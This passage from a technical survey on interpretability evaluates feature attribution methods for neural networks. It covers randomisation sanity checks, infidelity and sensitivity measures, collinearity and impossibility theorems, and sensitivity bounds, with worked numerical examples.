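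In the example of Haufe and colleagues, methods that give weight to X₂ also do well on removal tests, because no model can recover Y exactly without X₂. Passing a removal test therefore shows that the features help with the task when combined with the others, but not that each one is informative by itself.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this into a test with three versions, which randomise the weights all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer. If a heatmap hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned and may only trace the edges in the image. If it does change, it depends on the weights but could still be wrong, since a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would also pass.

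Two methods failed the original tests: guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing derivatives, and its combination with Grad-CAM.

Later work showed that the result depends on how the maps are compared. *A Note about* (2018), a reply defending integrated gradients, argues that the method's apparent failure came from such choices about the comparison. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of an image classifier and compared the maps from before and after. For gradients and integrated gradients, with and without smoothing, the rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18 with the signs of the scores kept, but between 0.57 and 0.62 with absolute values. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, which probably determined where the scores were large.

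*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The result also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the tests with two objects in each image, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer ordinary gradients to guided backpropagation.

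Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the rank correlation is low, and interprets this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

### Comparing predicted and actual changes

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced sensitivity-n, the property that the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed together.

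No method can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if features interact. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with 0 as the reference value. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, so each score must be 1. Setting both to 0 also lowers the output by 1, so the two scores must add up to 1. No pair of scores meets both conditions. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the five methods they studied, sensitivity-n holds for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

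They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the sums of the removed features' scores and the resulting changes in the output. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, was exact for single features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients did better on large sets. On a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

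When n equals the number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that complete methods therefore pass this check trivially. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score would not change the result.

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues does take scale into account. It is the average squared error

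E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where Φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and I·Φ is the sum of each feature's change times its score. The table shows the squared errors for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) if the reviewer removes the first feature, the second or both, each a third of the time.

| Scores | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
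| (1/2, 1/2), from integrated gradients | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| (2/3, 2/3), the best possible | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Integrated gradients have a lower infidelity than occlusion here, but if the reviewer removed only one feature at a time, occlusion would have an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients 1/4. Which method scores better therefore depends on which changes the reviewer makes. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from handwritten digits and measured an infidelity of 1.88 for integrated gradients, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for a method they had designed to minimise the error for square patches. SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they used the pattern of removals on which it is based.

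Infidelity and weight randomisation tests can also give conflicting results. On ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation had a lower (better) infidelity than ordinary gradients, 0.15 compared with 0.25, but it had failed the original randomisation test.

Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with max-sensitivity, their measure of an explanation's stability. For input changes of length up to r, it is

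max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A low max-sensitivity means the explanation is stable, but not that it is right. An explanation with the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, but gives no information about any of them. An explanation with a high max-sensitivity can also be correct. In the lender's model, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 0.5x₃, the gradient jumps from (0, 0, 0.5) to (2, 1, 0.5) as 2x₁ + x₂ passes 2, because the model's output starts to depend on income and savings there. On ImageNet, the method with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, also had the highest max-sensitivity.

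Moderate smoothing often improves both measures. Averaging the gradient scores over noisy copies of each digit lowered max-sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.28 and infidelity from 2.38 to 1.89.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features of a language model's internal activity with the measured effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 for SHAP applied to a linear classifier and 0.28 for SHAP applied to a small neural network. Neither set of scores significantly predicted the direction of the effects. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

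### Same predictions, different scores

Two models can make identical predictions and still get different scores, even from a method that makes no errors. One cause is computing the scores from logits rather than probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that any function of the input can be added equally to every logit without changing the softmax probabilities.

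Suppose one network has the logits (x₁, 0) for two classes, and another has (x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂). The difference between the logits is x₁ in both, so both give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)). But the gradient of the first logit is (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 5) in the second. The second gradient makes x₂ look five times as important as x₁, although x₂ has no effect on any prediction.

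A removal test that measures logits would not reveal this. At the input (1, 1), setting x₂ to 0 lowers the second network's first logit from 6 to 1, as the score of 5 implies, but the probability stays at 0.73. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in removal tests. They also suggest that logit gradients often look meaningful because they reflect what the network has learned about typical images of a class, which may differ from what it uses to distinguish the classes.

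Duplicated features have a similar effect. Suppose x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, perhaps because two columns record the same income. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then agree on every real input, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Each gradient correctly describes its own model, but none shows which column matters in the world, because the columns never differ in the data.

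Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general theorem about such cases, which they also verified with the proof checker Lean. If features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model it explains.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
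- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. (This differs from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features x₁ and x₂ are collinear, because training can produce one model that relies more on x₁ and another that relies more on x₂. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. Only leaving the two features tied avoids this conflict, which makes the ranking incomplete.

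Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which produces ties between interchangeable features. However, the average does not describe the model that rejected a particular loan applicant. They also object that a lender's stated reason for a rejection could switch between income and debt when the lender retrains its model. But both reasons could be accurate, because retraining produces a different model. The lender would be wrong only if it presented either reason as a fact about borrowers in general.

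Another solution is to score correlated features as a group. Raising both copies of the income column by 1 raises the output of all three models by 1, so all three get the same group score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also favours groups, and proves that separate scores fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a person can infer about a model's behaviour near an input x from the score of one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients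 and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally satisfy this.

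Now take any two ways the model might behave in the neighbourhood, such as rising with income or falling with income, and any rule for choosing between them from the scores. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and q the same for the second. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss, with p = q = 1/2, already reaches this limit.

To see why, suppose a model uses only income, the applicant's income is 0.5, and the baseline income is 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0.5) − f(0). The table describes three such models, whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

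| Model | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Score | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | Output rises |

The score depends on the output at an income of 0, which has no bearing on what a small raise would do. Models A and B therefore have the same score even though they respond to a raise in opposite ways, and models A and C have opposite scores even though they respond identically between 0.4 and 0.6.

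The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class. It does not show that the scores are misleading for every trained network, and it does not apply if the model is known to be linear. It also does not apply to gradients when the changes are very small, because the derivative of a differentiable model correctly describes its response to a small enough change. How small depends on the model, and gradients still fail for larger changes, for example in flat regions.

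Trained networks might be simpler than the theorem's worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests used single pixels, though, which are a poor unit for most explanations.

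Integrated gradients and SHAP still correctly divide up a difference from a baseline, which is arguably all they are meant to do, but people also use the scores for other purposes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's result.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing a narrow question and testing it directly on the model. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an output responds to a feature that may rise by up to 0.05, and counts a response of 0.01 or more as important. If the output never changes faster than the feature (a Lipschitz constant of 1), any important response must change the output over at least a fifth of the interval. Each randomly chosen value then has at least a 20% chance of revealing the response, so 11 runs of the model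 have at least a 91% chance of finding it. The formula Bilodeau and colleagues give implies a 40% chance per run, which is too high if the response occurs only at the very end of the interval. Testing features jointly takes many more runs, which they estimate at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

Other methods drop at least one of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, and builds its scores from very simple functions whose explanation seems clear. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover it. A method that the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable, so it needs to be tested separately.

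### What a sensitivity bound can settle

Measuring feature sensitivity answers one of these narrow questions, and the worst-case form of the measure comes from differential privacy. If the local feature sensitivity of income is zero for an applicant, no permitted change to her income alone can alter the output. Changing income and another feature together might still alter it, as with the classifier that requires people to be old and have a high income.

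If every combination of values is permitted, a global feature sensitivity of zero proves that the model's output does not depend on the feature at all. But if two columns carry the same information, as the "smoker" and "non-smoker" columns do, and only inputs where they are consistent are permitted, both have a sensitivity of zero even if the model depends on nothing else.

A large sensitivity proves only that at least one permitted change would have a large effect on the output. That change might require an income that almost nobody has, and the sensitivity does not show whether the change would raise or lower the output.

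An upper limit on sensitivity can also show that an explanation is wrong. Suppose a network adds noise, as PixelDP does, so that changing one feature satisfies the privacy inequality with ε = 0.1. If its average score for a class is 0.5, changing that feature can only move the average to between 0.45 and 0.55. An explanation that implies a change of 0.2 must be wrong. At ε = 2, the limits are 0.07 and 1, which rules out very little. Even a tight limit cannot confirm an explanation that stays within it, because the true effect may be much smaller.

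Sensitivities also don't show how a network computes its output or why its designers should accept the result. For example, one network could compute x₁ directly, while another computes max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) with two units. The networks work differently inside, but their outputs are equal for every input, so all their feature sensitivities are equal too.
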